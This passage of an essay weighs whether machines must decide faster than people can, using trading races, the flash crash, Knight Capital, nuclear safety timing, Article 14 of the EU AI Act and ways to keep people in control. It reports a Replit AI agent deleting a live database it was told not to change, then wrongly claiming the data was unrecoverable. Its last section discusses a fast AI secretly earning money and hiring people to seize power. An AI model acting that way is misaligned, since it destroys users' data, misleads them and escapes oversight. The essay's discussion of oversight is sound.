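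The market maker can lose money this way even if nobody has secret information. Suppose it and five rivals see the Chicago price at the same moment and have identical equipment. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the market maker has a one-in-six chance of being first. It loses $40 whenever it isn't, an average loss of about $33 per jump. If it trades 10,000 shares with ordinary investors between jumps, it must earn an extra third of a cent per share to break even. It does this by widening the spread, so those investors pay for its losses.

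Each of the five rivals gains less than $7 per jump on average. A rival that becomes five microseconds faster than everyone else gains the full $40 every time, so tiny improvements are worth a lot of money. In 2010 the company Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey, at a reported cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links cut it below 9 within a few years.

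Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this trade between Chicago futures and a New York fund. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each one hardly changed, so firms had to be much faster to make the same money.

### Who sets the deadline

Unlike the missile in Emil Michael's scenario, a stale offer has no fixed deadline. It stays available until somebody takes or cancels it, so the deadline is whenever the fastest rival's message arrives. A trader who automates can therefore still be too late, since the losers of these races are machines, and most of them lose to other machines.

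*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In an invented example, two firms compete for stale offers worth $10 million a year, and faster equipment costs $3 million. If the firms have equal equipment, they share the $10 million. Otherwise, the faster firm takes it all. The table shows one firm's yearly profit.

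| | Rival keeps old equipment | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps old equipment | $5 million | Nothing |
| Firm upgrades | $7 million | $2 million |

Each firm does better by upgrading, whether or not its rival does, so both upgrade and earn $2 million each instead of $5 million. "They will automate, so we must too" is sound advice for either firm, but it doesn't follow that the faster market is better.

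A truce between the two firms wouldn't help investors, who would still lose the $10 million. The firms can take this money because the exchange gives priority to whichever message arrives first, even if only by a microsecond. That rule made sense when people shouted orders across a room. An exchange or its regulator can change it, but neither firm can do so alone.

### What the races cost

Until recently nobody could measure these races properly, because ordinary market data record only the winner. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed orders and cancellations that came too late. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

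Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person needs 213 milliseconds to click a mouse, more than 20,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than a loser's and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

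The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume, so these small amounts add up. Six firms won 82% of the races, and much of their profit came from slower market participants. Averaged over all trading outside the races, the cost was about 0.0053%, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. The spread investors paid was a little over 0.03%, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper by this measure.

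Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from one country to estimate the total for the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?* gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the assumptions. The data are also 11 years old. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago futures, still found orders arriving within microseconds of one another. It gives races as the most likely explanation, though the public data don't include the failed orders that would prove it.

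This costs most investors little, and far less than they saved when computers replaced trading floors, but it is hard to see what they get in return. For example, a share price that adjusts five microseconds sooner does not help anyone decide whether to build a factory.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the findings US regulators published that September. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when markets were already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

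High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few real buyers had appeared. By 2:45:28 outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

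At that point the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Firms could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place until an auction set a new opening price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because they traded on other exchanges. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, some at a penny a share. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

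The fund company had previously taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand. This time it used a program that ignored the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. Competition doesn't explain the speed, since the company was protecting shares it already owned and wasn't racing anyone.

The high-frequency traders didn't start the crash either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms traded much as they had on the previous three days. But their speed made the market look deeper than it was. The combined net holdings of these firms and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

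### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The US markets regulator, the SEC, describes the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new trading programme that day. The SEC had approved it on 3 July, so brokers whose customers wanted to join on the first day had four weeks to get their final software running.

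A Knight technician copied the new software to seven computers but missed the eighth, and no colleague checked. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software used a signal that had once switched on the old program, and a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that told the old program when an order was complete. When trading opened at 9:30, the old program began sending orders and didn't stop. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

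Knight's staff had plenty of warning. From about 8:01 an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. While the orders continued, technicians removed the new software from the seven computers that were working correctly, which activated the old program there too and made things worse.

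Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. Together, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. The account where these trades collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At that rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second, and even one set at $200 million would have acted in less than a minute and a half.

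The speed argument is right that people are the wrong safeguard at this speed. But people at Knight could have set the limit months before, and a second technician could have found the missing copy in a few minutes on any day that week, whatever its rivals did. By the time the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, another trading firm had taken it over.

### Pausing the market

A *circuit breaker* stops trading for a set time after prices move too far. The five-second stop in Chicago was hardly long enough for a person to work out why the market had stopped, so it mainly gave other computers time to place orders. For most of the trading day, US exchanges now also halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, which gives people time to telephone one another. Since a halt applies to everyone, no firm falls behind by waiting.

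The evidence for circuit breakers is mixed. A single recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it. In March 2020, as covid spread, the 15-minute halt was triggered on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but prices kept falling over the following days because the bad news was real.

China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the first day, prices fell 5%, trading stopped, and within minutes of resuming the fall reached 7%. The same thing happened three days later, and the authorities then suspended the rules. A badly chosen limit can create a deadline, because investors who fear they will soon be unable to sell have a reason to sell at once.

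A pause also has to cover every place where the same asset trades. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares during the flash crash while other exchanges carried on, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early view that this made matters worse. The regulators played this down in their final report. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange and so had an interest in praising its system, urged regulators to require similar pauses everywhere. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee agreed that the five-second stop had worked, but warned that it might be too short after major news.

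### Trading ten times a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose removing most of the reason for the race by replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval without ranking them by arrival time, then execute all trades at the single price that lets the most shares change hands.

In the earlier example of the stale offer at $100.01, the market maker would usually see the Chicago price and cancel before the auction, even if its equipment is a few microseconds slower than a rival's. A rival with a five-microsecond advantage can exploit it only if the price jumps in the last five microseconds of the interval, a chance of one in 20,000. If several rivals do catch the offer, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.05 and gives most of the $40 back to the market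 maker. A person would not notice the wait of a tenth of a second.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also predicted fewer small flash crashes, because market makers who don't fear stale offers can offer more shares. A laboratory experiment by Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas (2020) supports part of the case. People traded in both kinds of market, and those in the batch auctions spent less on speed and paid less to trade. Real traders, though, have far more ways to get round a rule than laboratory volunteers do.

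Few exchanges have adopted the idea as their main way of trading. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. A batch exchange has to compete with continuous ones, and if the price moves elsewhere during the interval, traders may prefer an exchange where they can act at once. Exchanges also profit from the race by selling fast data and space beside their computers. A rule requiring every exchange to use batches would deal with both problems, but it would impose a design that no large stock market has tried at such short intervals.

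### Crises that last minutes

The strongest argument that finance moves too fast for people concerns whole crises. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In a stressed market, a bank or fund must either hold its investments or try to sell before others do. AI can make that choice quickly, and firms that use similar models and data are likely to choose the same way. If they all hold, the crisis may never start, but if they all sell, it will be sudden and severe. A firm that keeps people in the decision will be among the last to sell, so every firm has a reason to remove them.

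Central banks usually respond to a crisis by deciding whom to lend to and on what terms. In their policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) propose *triggered facilities*, which would provide support automatically under rules set in advance. Their column *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024), reposted on Naked Capitalism, adds that such rules might prevent some crises altogether. Deposit insurance works this way, because customers who are sure of their money needn't rush to withdraw it.

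American officials rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors over a weekend, when the banks were closed. They wouldn't have that time in a crisis that began and ended on a Tuesday morning. They could gain time by closing markets, much as President Roosevelt shut every US bank for a week in March 1933. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that switching off the AI would work, since the financial system may depend on it and a shutdown could do more damage than the crisis. An exchange can stop matching orders without switching off anybody's AI, but firms could still withdraw deposits or refuse to renew loans, which is how many crises spread.

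Automatic support has serious problems. Every crisis is different, so a trigger based on the last one may miss the next. Central banks also prefer to leave firms unsure of a rescue, because firms that are sure of one take bigger risks. A trading program might learn to push prices down until it triggered the support.

The cost of a false trigger depends on the kind of support. A central bank that lends for one day against government bonds, at a high interest rate, loses very little if there was no emergency. One that automatically buys risky loans from a failing bank may lose billions and reward the people who made those loans. The case for a trigger is therefore much stronger for the first kind of support.

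The Bank of England has prepared part of its crisis response in advance. When British government bond prices collapsed in September 2022, the Bank took five days to start buying. In January 2025 it opened a facility that lends to pension funds and insurers against such bonds. The terms and the list of eligible borrowers are ready beforehand, which removes most of the slow work. Officials still decide when to activate the facility, and they can probably make that decision in hours but not in minutes.

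Danielsson and Uthemann base their forecast on a theoretical model, and no financial crisis has yet moved at the speed they describe. Official bodies share some of their worry. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in November 2024 that reliance on a few AI suppliers and similar models could make firms trade alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee said trading programs might learn to profit from crises and help cause them. Both mostly called for closer monitoring. The International Monetary Fund suggested in October 2024 that exchanges might need new circuit breakers for AI-driven trading.

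### Rivals with no exchange between them

States face the same incentives as the two firms in the table, and the loser of a race between armies may lose far more than either firm would. But an exchange can slow every trader at once, without inspecting their software or trusting their promises, because all their orders pass through its computers.

States have no equivalent of an exchange, so they would need an agreement to prevent a flash war, and compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an army can switch a weapon from human approval to automatic fire in seconds, and switch it back before an inspection. Rivals without a common authority do sometimes agree on ways to gain time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. The link was easier to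 agree on than a limit on weapons because neither side had to give up any military strength.

Other remedies don't need the rival's consent. Knight could have limited its own losses whatever other brokers did, and an army can restrict how many shots its machines fire before a person must authorize more. Such a limit may put the army at a disadvantage in a fight, but it protects the army from its own faulty software. A country can also reduce the advantage of acting first, as batch auctions do for traders and missile submarines do for nuclear powers.

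## Ways to keep the decision with people

The speed argument's fifth premise is that no other arrangement both meets the deadline and leaves the decision with people. One workable alternative refutes this in a given case, and engineers have used several for decades.

### Deciding in advance

People can make the decision in advance, when nobody is in a hurry, by setting a rule for the machine to follow. With an implanted defibrillator, for example, a cardiologist sets the heart rate at which the device should treat a dangerous rhythm and how long it should wait first. The patient may be unconscious within seconds of the rhythm starting, so doctor and patient have to discuss the settings in the clinic, perhaps years before the device acts.

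The usual settings on implanted defibrillators made them act too soon. Some fast rhythms stop by themselves, and a device can misclassify a harmless rhythm as dangerous. In a trial of 1,500 patients that Moss and colleagues published in 2012, raising the heart rate that triggered treatment from 170 beats a minute to 200 cut the risk of unnecessary treatment by 79% and roughly halved the risk of death. Keeping the lower threshold but waiting 60 seconds before treating cut unnecessary treatment by nearly as much. Doctors could then change the settings of other patients' devices, but until the trial many devices had the same poor settings.

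Limits on place, time and target make a rule safer. Suppose a ship's automatic gun encounters a situation its designers didn't foresee once in every 1,000 hours of operation. If the gun is on all year, this will happen about nine times. If the captain switches it on only when an attack is likely, for 20 hours in total, the chance of this happening is about 2%. The captain can also judge each time whether the rule suits the surroundings, but the ship is less protected against a surprise attack.

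People disagree about whether a machine that follows such a rule is carrying out a human decision. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe two conditions for meaningful human control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted from a theory of moral responsibility. The mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person responsible must own that mechanism. An officer who understands and approves a rule can meet the ownership condition. The first condition is harder, because a rule responds only to the reasons its writers thought of. Stanislav Petrov's doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles would not have affected a program that only counted launches. Liu and Xu use the term "rule blind zone" for situations that preset rules don't cover, where the machine has to rely on people's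 judgement.

Advance rules also shift responsibility from the operator to the people who write the criteria and switch the machine on. That would have been fairer to the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado, since other people had set the criteria that misled them. But this shift works only if the organisation records who chose each limit and why. Otherwise a rule may remain in place after everyone who understood it has left, as the old program did at Knight Capital.

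A rule set in advance is a decision about a kind of case, so it works best when the cases are alike. Missiles diving at a ship are very similar in the ways that matter, whereas people suspected of being militants are not.

### Buying time

The nuclear industry designs plants so that operators don't have to act quickly. The US industry standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI, 1984) gave designers a way to decide whether operators could perform a safety action or an automatic system had to. The current version is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

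According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after control room staff learn that a safety system has to operate. If a fault needs a faster response, a machine should start that response.

Suppose that after a fault, operators have 35 minutes from the alarm to refill a cooling tank, and refilling takes 10 minutes. The designer may assume that operators start 30 minutes after the alarm and so finish at 40 minutes, which is too late. The designer can automate the refill or fit a larger tank. A tank that lasts an hour leaves the job to the operators, with 20 minutes to spare.

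ONR acknowledges that nobody calculated the 30 minutes from how long operators need. The rule rests on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar assumption in 1982, when it considered requiring plants to automate more of their operators' tasks. NRC's *Item B-17* gives the failure rates it used:

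| Who acts | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Trained operators, soon after the fault | 1 in 100 |
| Trained operators, later and under less stress | 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic controls | 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, extra time makes operators ten times more reliable, but the machine is still ten times more reliable than they are. The figures are rough planning assumptions, and the agency thought its cost-benefit comparison could be off by a factor of 10 to 100. It estimated the change would cost $72 million for 143 plants. In 2000 it closed the matter without new requirements, because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

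The 30-minute rule does take one power away from British operators. They shouldn't be able to switch off a safety system while it is responding correctly to a real demand, though they should be able to start it early or step in if it fails. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. Emergency pumps started automatically, but operators misread the state of the reactor and cut the flow of water within minutes. About half the core melted. The speed argument is right about the decision to start cooling, but automating that decision gives people time to make the ones that follow.

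Newer nuclear plants can give operators days to respond to a loss of power. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses passive cooling, which relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water instead of powered pumps. *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout* states that the reactor can go 72 hours without operator action, after which staff have to transfer more water. At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, operators had to improvise cooling within hours of the tsunami.

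The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) calls the time a plant can stay safe without human action its "grace period". The agency warns that passive equipment can still break or be sabotaged, and that the length of a grace period depends on which accidents the designers considered. It advises against calling a plant "walkaway safe" because people could take the term to mean that staff can leave. Britain's 30-minute expectation likewise covers the faults a plant's designers planned for, not the most severe accidents.

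A grace period, which gives people time to decide, is hard to add later. Designers need to specify a larger tank before anyone pours the concrete, and a country needs to build its missile submarines before a crisis starts.

### Slowing or narrowing the machine

Factories slow industrial robots when a person has to work beside them. International safety standards limit a robot to 250 millimetres per second while someone inside its cage is programming it by hand. At that speed, the arm moves about 5 centimetres in the 213 milliseconds a person needs for a simple reaction, compared with 43 centimetres at 2 metres per second. The programmer also holds a switch that stops the robot if they let go or squeeze too hard.

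At that speed the robot would be too slow for ordinary production, so factories fence it off and run it at full speed once the programmer has left. Slowing down costs even more when there are competitors, unless a rule slows them all, as batch auctions do for traders.

Organisations can also restrict what the machine may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates access control, which limits the data an AI agent can see, from "action control", which limits what it can do at the moment it acts. It also treats recommending, deciding and executing as different steps. A hospital's agent might have permission to read a patient's records and recommend a dose but not to set the pump.

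Limiting what a program may do works badly if the step it is forbidden to take is the urgent one. A program that could only advise Spain's grid operators to connect reactors would have been little use in the last 38 seconds before the blackout. When there is plenty of time, the main danger is that review becomes a formality, because the person who sets the pump may come to accept every recommendation.

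### Holding actions

A machine can sometimes act at once to prevent harm from getting worse and leave the final decision to a person. Banks do this with suspicious card payments. A program blocks the payment in a fraction of a second, and the bank messages the customer to ask whether it was genuine. If it was, the customer has to try again, an inconvenience that is more serious when, for example, they need petrol at night.

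The cost depends on how long the hold lasts. As before, let *m* be the machine's error rate, *h* the person's, and *L* the loss from a wrong final decision. If holding does *k* units of harm per minute and the person takes *t* minutes, the average losses are:

Hold, then let a person decide: *kt* + *hL*

Let the machine decide at once: *mL*

Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time and a person 1%, a wrong decision costs 1,000, and holding a decision until a person can make it costs 2 a minute. Letting the machine decide costs 50 on average. Holding the decision for a person costs an average of 40 if they take 15 minutes and 70 if they take half an hour, including the cost of their errors. The hold is worthwhile only if the person decides in under 20 minutes, so an organisation that uses holds needs somebody on duty to end them in time.

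Holding works only if the machine has a safe action to take. ONR says it may trust a crane driver to respond in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control and can make any fault safe by stopping the crane. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. The IAEA points out that equipment can be fail-safe for one kind of failure and dangerous for another, as with the Spanish power stations that protected themselves by disconnecting.

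Some actions are also less reversible than they look. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a confidential file that an agent has published.

### Samples, exceptions and results

When a machine makes more decisions than people can check, they can thoroughly check a random sample. Colorado has audited its elections this way since 2017. Machines count the votes, and officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the machines' records. In a contest decided by two percentage points, a few hundred ballots are usually enough to confirm the winner, however many people voted. If the sample shows too many discrepancies, officials check more ballots and, if necessary, count them all by hand.

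The audit works because the result isn't final until weeks after the vote. If the machine's decisions take effect at once, a sample can only improve later ones. It is also better at finding common errors than rare ones. If a fraction *p* of decisions are wrong and a reviewer examines *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A sample of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one error if one decision in 100 is wrong, but only a 3% chance if one in 10,000 is. The reviewer must also recognise the error. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, their chance of finding at least one would fall from 95% to about a third. They should do better than the testers, because reviewing a sample leaves more time for each decision.

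Organisations can also have people check the cases most likely to be wrong. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with a background in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks, or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The study was small and looked at how people experienced the task, so it doesn't show that this approach caught more errors. Borderline cases also exclude mistakes the AI makes confidently, which is a good reason to keep checking a random sample.

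Liu and Xu propose dividing decisions by risk. AI could handle routine customer support alone and, under human supervision, suggest which posts a website should remove, but it could only assist a person with autonomous weapons. This division doesn't account for how quickly a decision must be made. The stakes are very high for an autonomous gun on a ship, yet the crew may have only two seconds to decide. The rules for the gun deserve the most careful review, even though nobody can review each shot before it is fired.

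### Machines that check machines

Another machine can check each decision within the deadline and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. If the first machine is wrong 1% of the time and the checker misses 10% of errors, only one decision in 1,000 gets through with an error. But this assumes the checker is at least as good at catching the first machine's errors as other errors. If both machines tend to make the same mistakes, the checker may miss nearly all of them.

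The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two computers to measure its position and movement. They ran identical software, which tried to store a number too large for the space available. The backup failed first, and the main computer failed 72 milliseconds later for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off.

Writing the software separately helps less than one might expect. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. They reported in 1986 that at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of a million tests, far more than would be expected if the errors were unrelated. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

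Two AI models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. A different kind of checker is better, such as a second type of sensor or a simple limit like the one Knight Capital failed to connect to its trading system. A spending limit can't distinguish good trades from bad ones, but it won't repeat the trading program's mistakes. A strict checker also blocks more good decisions, which sends some of the queue back to people for review.

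### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
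- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 requires a human in the loop for every decision only in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. For everything else, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity.

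Holding an action or making it reversible fits Article 14 best, because the overseer then has time to choose and a safe state to return to. Setting a rule in advance probably isn't enough by itself, since people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Reviewing a sample of decisions could be part of the oversight, but the company would also need a way to override decisions outside the sample, for instance when a customer complains. A second machine can help the overseer without replacing them. If a system completes an irreversible action in a twentieth of a second, a person can only use the stop button to prevent the next one. A regulator might accept that as proportionate for a safety device that works like an airbag, but nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret the article.

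A company could also formally meet these requirements and still have poor oversight. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own conduct (which a very tired person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mostly with power and knowledge. It does require that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine, but awareness may not be enough, since developers who had heard of incidents with AI agents still often approved an agent's actions without looking closely.

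### The missile again

Article 14 wouldn't apply to Emil Michael's missile shield even in Europe, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* sets out. The six arrangements can still be tried on the shield. Michael told Pirate Wires that, in the 90 seconds available, the AI might also have to choose a weapon.

An advance rule fits this case well. Officials could let the system fire at an object only if it is above a certain height, is on course for American territory and doesn't match any launch that another country has announced. They could also switch the system on only for limited periods when the risk of attack rises, though that would leave the country exposed to a surprise attack at other times. They would need to manage the list of announced launches very carefully. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket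 it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

People may get more time if the machine launches the interceptor and a person can still call it off. In the earlier example, sensors needed 30 seconds and the interceptor needed 50, which left a person 10 seconds to approve the shot. If the machine launches as soon as the sensors finish, the interceptor arrives after about 80 seconds, and a person has most of its 50-second flight to order it to turn away. This may waste an interceptor, and it requires a radio link that an enemy could jam. It also moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, because the shot goes ahead if they do nothing.

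A second kind of sensor could check the first within the deadline, although a good decoy might fool both. Reviewing test firings would help officials improve the rule before an attack. Slowing the machine would defeat its purpose. Gaining time would require detecting the missile earlier or placing interceptors closer to it, which is expensive but may be possible. If the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's version, its flight lasts about half an hour, so people might have several minutes to approve a shot later in the flight.

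Michael is therefore right that a machine may have to choose the moment to fire. But people can still decide what it is allowed to fire at, when to switch it on, and perhaps whether to call off a shot.

### An agent changing live software

In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told the agent to make no changes. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes.

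Both measures narrow the agent's task, and most of the other arrangements suit this case too. A company could set a rule in advance that lets the agent restart a server or return to the previous version of a program, but not delete customers' data. The agent could release each change to 1% of users first, and a simple monitor could withdraw it if errors rose. Engineers could approve the agent's plan at the start, since users of Claude Code seem to read plans more carefully than individual commands. They could later review a random sample of its changes. If the agent writes both the program and its tests, somebody else should write a few of the tests, because the agent is likely to repeat any misunderstanding in both.

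None of this slows urgent work much. If the program is failing, the agent can restore the old version in seconds, and an engineer can then spend an hour deciding what to do next. During an attack, the agent can disconnect the affected server. These arrangements don't work for changes that nobody can undo, such as sending a million emails or permanently deleting records. Such changes rarely have to happen within seconds, so the company can require a person's approval for each one. There should be few enough requests for that person to read each one properly.

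The AI Act would treat such agents differently depending on what they do. The European Commission's list of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a data network to suit customers. A tool that only warns grid operators of a coming outage isn't high-risk either, because the operators decide what to do. But a tool that looks for anomalies to support decisions about shutting down parts of the grid is high-risk, so limiting a machine to advice doesn't always exempt it from Article 14.

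### When none of them works

All six arrangements fail if the decision is due within seconds, nobody foresaw the situation well enough to write a rule for it, and every option, including doing nothing, may cause serious, irreversible harm. People then have no time to decide, and the machine has no safe way to wait for them. Another machine could check the decision, but nobody would know whether the check was reliable in such a situation.

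The last seconds before the Iberian blackout came close to such a case, although Spain could have prepared for them by requiring automatic voltage control from its renewable plants, as Portugal did. A clearer case would be an unfamiliar attack on a hospital's network in which the attacker is about to change the settings of the drug pumps, but disconnecting the network would stop the pumps. The speed argument would favour letting a machine decide if its expected loss were smaller than the default loss, but nobody could have a good estimate of its error rate without having tested it on that kind of attack. The hospital would do better to buy pumps that keep running at their last safe setting when the network goes down.

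## If machines think far faster at everything

The fast machines discussed so far each do a limited kind of work, such as firing a gun or changing software, so people can prepare for them. The speed argument's second extension would hand government to machines. This proposal is easier to defend if AI can do every mental task at least as well as a person and much faster, because new situations might then arise before people could write rules for them.

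In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It could do more than an hour's thinking while a teacup fell from a table, and nine minutes' while a message went from London to New York and back. Speed alone wouldn't make it wise, and Bostrom used a separate term, quality superintelligence, for a system that is far cleverer than people even if it is no faster.

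Some scholars reject this view of the future. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces it to 1990s science fiction and argues that even human-level AI won't produce a bureaucracy without people. But many people building AI take the idea seriously, and it is the hardest case for critics of the speed argument to answer.

### People in slow motion

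Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, noticed that people he warned about AI usually asked for a single scenario in which it could go wrong. They would then think of a way to prevent that scenario and stop worrying. He began instead to show them a slow-motion film of people at a railway station and ask them to imagine AI deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people. At that speed, people would seem as still as plants or rocks. Critch feared that a civilisation of machines would have as little regard for people as people have for plants and insects.

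Critch said he had tried the comparison on about 30 people, with and without the film, and that they all became more thoughtful. This is evidence that the comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the comparison is accurate. The figure of 10 million comes from comparing transistors with neurons, which is weak evidence of how fast a whole machine thinks. One reader of Critch's post considered a factor of 100 quite plausible and thought the argument would mostly still hold at that speed. Another calculated from the frame rates that the film is only about 26 times slower than real life.

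### Steps that thinking doesn't shorten

The main objection to Critch's comparison is that much of the world would keep its usual pace, as with the engine tests. Concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength, and a cargo ship takes about a month to sail from China to northern Europe.

One critic used the example of a military drone that needs an operator's approval to fire. Removing the operator saves the time spent waiting for approval, but the drone still has to fly to its target. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so flying 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy. No existing drone could reach that speed, however fast its software. The critic accepted that a faster mind might choose better targets and so achieve more at ordinary flying speed.

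Defenders of Critch's comparison replied that a fast system could do many things in parallel. It couldn't make anyone talk faster, but it could hold 1,000 telephone conversations at once without handling any of them less well. If each call lasted ten minutes, it would complete 6,000 an hour. It could also check its facts and consider several versions of each sentence without a noticeable pause. One participant imagined it earning money from hundreds of jobs under different names, then hiring people for physical work. The critic agreed that this would be a real advantage, but thought a plan to seize power this way still depended on too many people doing what the plan required.

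Working in parallel doesn't speed up steps that have to happen in order. Pouring a thousand concrete floors at once, for example, doesn't make any of them harden sooner. But another participant pointed out that if people are the slow step, AI systems that found ways around them, or people who delegated more to AI, would have an advantage over those who waited. On this view the objection isn't reassuring, because the delay that protects people also gives rivals a reason to remove them from decisions.

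The same participant compared the situation to a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year, a speed difference of about 90 times. The slower side also gets a very secure room for its discussions, which represents people's ability to keep secrets from a machine, but the room would hardly make up for the lost days.

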